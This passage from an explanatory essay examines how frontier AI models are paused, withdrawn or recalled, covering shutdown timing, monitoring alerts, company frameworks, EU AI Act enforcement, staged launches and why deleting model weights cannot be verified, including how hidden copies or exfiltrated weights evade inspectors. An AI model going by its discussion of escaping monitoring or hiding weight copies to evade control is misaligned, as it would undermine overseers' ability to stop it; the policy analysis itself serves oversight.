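OpenAI has since made it faster to stop such models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

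When a person has to order the shutdown, most of the delay comes before the order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's aim to issue a monitoring alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Someone then has to decide whether the alert is serious. Cutting the shutdown from 35 seconds to five would barely change t in the formula for r, while halving the time to an alert could save 15 minutes.

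### Plans and laws that rely on withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed procedures for withdrawing models well before these incidents. They called such measures "deployment corrections" and divided the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, have a team ready, and agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or remove a model. Many contracts still lacked such an agreement when Fable 5 went offline three years later.

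Companies' own rules concentrate on the decision to launch. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

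OpenAI has also published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers incident response and is meant to meet legal requirements, including those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the decision earlier still, by requiring a developer to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. If this documentation is honest and someone independent checks it, the developer later needs to withdraw fewer models.

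These plans need pause conditions that people can apply quickly. Anthropic and the US government spent a crucial day in June disagreeing about whether a minor bypass was serious enough to justify a pause, because neither had committed to an answer beforehand. Commey suggests that a developer write down, before release, which events would reopen the decision. His examples are a new open-weight model from abroad, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. A bypass above an agreed severity would be a sensible addition.

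The EU's AI Act lets public authorities order a withdrawal, but it uses the word more narrowly, to mean keeping a system from reaching new customers. A "recall" means getting the system back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider that shuts down a hosted model withdraws and recalls it at once.

Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the rules can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As originally enacted, the Act gave the Commission these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

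Such an order could work well against a hosted model with customers in Europe, because the company can cut off access within hours and risks losing revenue if it refuses. But the 15 days begin only after an authority has investigated and reached a decision. The Commission's investigation of Grok, under the Digital Services Act, had been open for most of 2026 without a result. If an investigation takes nine months and the harm would have lasted a year, r can't be higher than 0.25.

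The Act can do much less about open weights. An authority can make a publisher delete its official copy and can act against European companies that keep using the model, but a recall order can't remove copies from private computers.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

If a government decided that a model was too dangerous for even its developer to keep, it would want proof that the developer had deleted the weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls proving deletion an unsolved problem.

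Ordinary training creates many copies of a model's weights, because developers run the model on thousands of chips at once and save the weights repeatedly so that they can resume after a fault. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Even tamper-proof records of the training might miss a copy, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. This would be easier for an insider at the developer than for a thief.

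Suppose training left 50 copies and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The inspectors can confirm that they destroyed 50 copies, but not that those were the only ones. A rival government has even less reason to be sure, since the developer and the developer's government may both want to keep a copy.

A hidden copy would also be much easier to run than the original model was to train. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few chips. Inspectors could look for large training centres but would struggle to find every small cluster. He concludes that avoiding training a catastrophically dangerous model would take far fewer resources than containing it afterwards.

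Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, but the difficulty of proving deletion doesn't depend on that view. Proving deletion matters less for an ordinary pause, because a provider that suspends a model intends to bring it back and so keeps the weights. Customers only need to see that the model no longer responds, but they can't see whether the company still uses it internally. The weights can also be stolen while the model is withdrawn from the public.

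The problem is more serious for a plan that treats deletion as the last resort. If the worst outcome is that somebody runs the model in secret, a developer can't credibly promise to delete it after launch if necessary, because nobody could verify the deletion. Barnett also warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. This is an extreme case of Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting, because the new information may arrive too late to use.

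### Choices before launch that raise r

The most useful choice is to offer the model only on the provider's own servers, which lowers k and shortens t. But this also gives the provider power over defenders, as Hugging Face discovered. Commey proposes either an emergency mode for identified responders, with detailed logs and a later review, or an approved model that responders could run themselves.

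Starting with a small group of users can also help, because the provider can choose users who will benefit a lot and are unlikely to misuse the model, and can apply what it learns from them to everyone else. This answers much of OpenAI's case for learning from real use, since a developer can do some of that learning before it opens a model to the public. Having fewer users isn't an advantage in itself. If a launch to a tenth of the users brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, the comparison between b and q(1 − r)H doesn't change.

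The first stage has to be large or long enough to find the problem. If a serious fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, 1,000 sessions have about a 10% chance of revealing it. The provider needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Trusted users may never try what an attacker would, so this group should include people whose job is to break the model.

OpenAI combined several of these measures with GPT-6 Astra. In early August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability and expanded its tests, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, with wider access to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful hacking capabilities. A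 few days is probably enough to find common faults, but not rare ones or ones that appear only after weeks of use, so restricting the strongest capabilities for longer was the more valuable precaution.

A developer can also limit what it publishes about how the model works, as OpenAI did with o1. This lowers k but makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims, so the best details to withhold are those that would help someone reproduce the dangerous ability. If the danger comes from a particular flaw, the developer can publish a hash of the details now and the details themselves after the flaw is fixed, as Anthropic did for some of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found.

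Repairing vulnerable systems before launch reduces H instead of raising r. In the original example, halving H from 500 to 250 lowers the break-even r from 0.8 to 0.6, so the launch can break even with a less effective withdrawal. Commey recommends tying the launch to finished work, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. Microsoft's researchers and the DNA companies did roughly this when they updated the screening software before publishing its weakness. A fixed date is easier to announce, but if the repairs are late, the launch goes ahead with most of the harm still possible.
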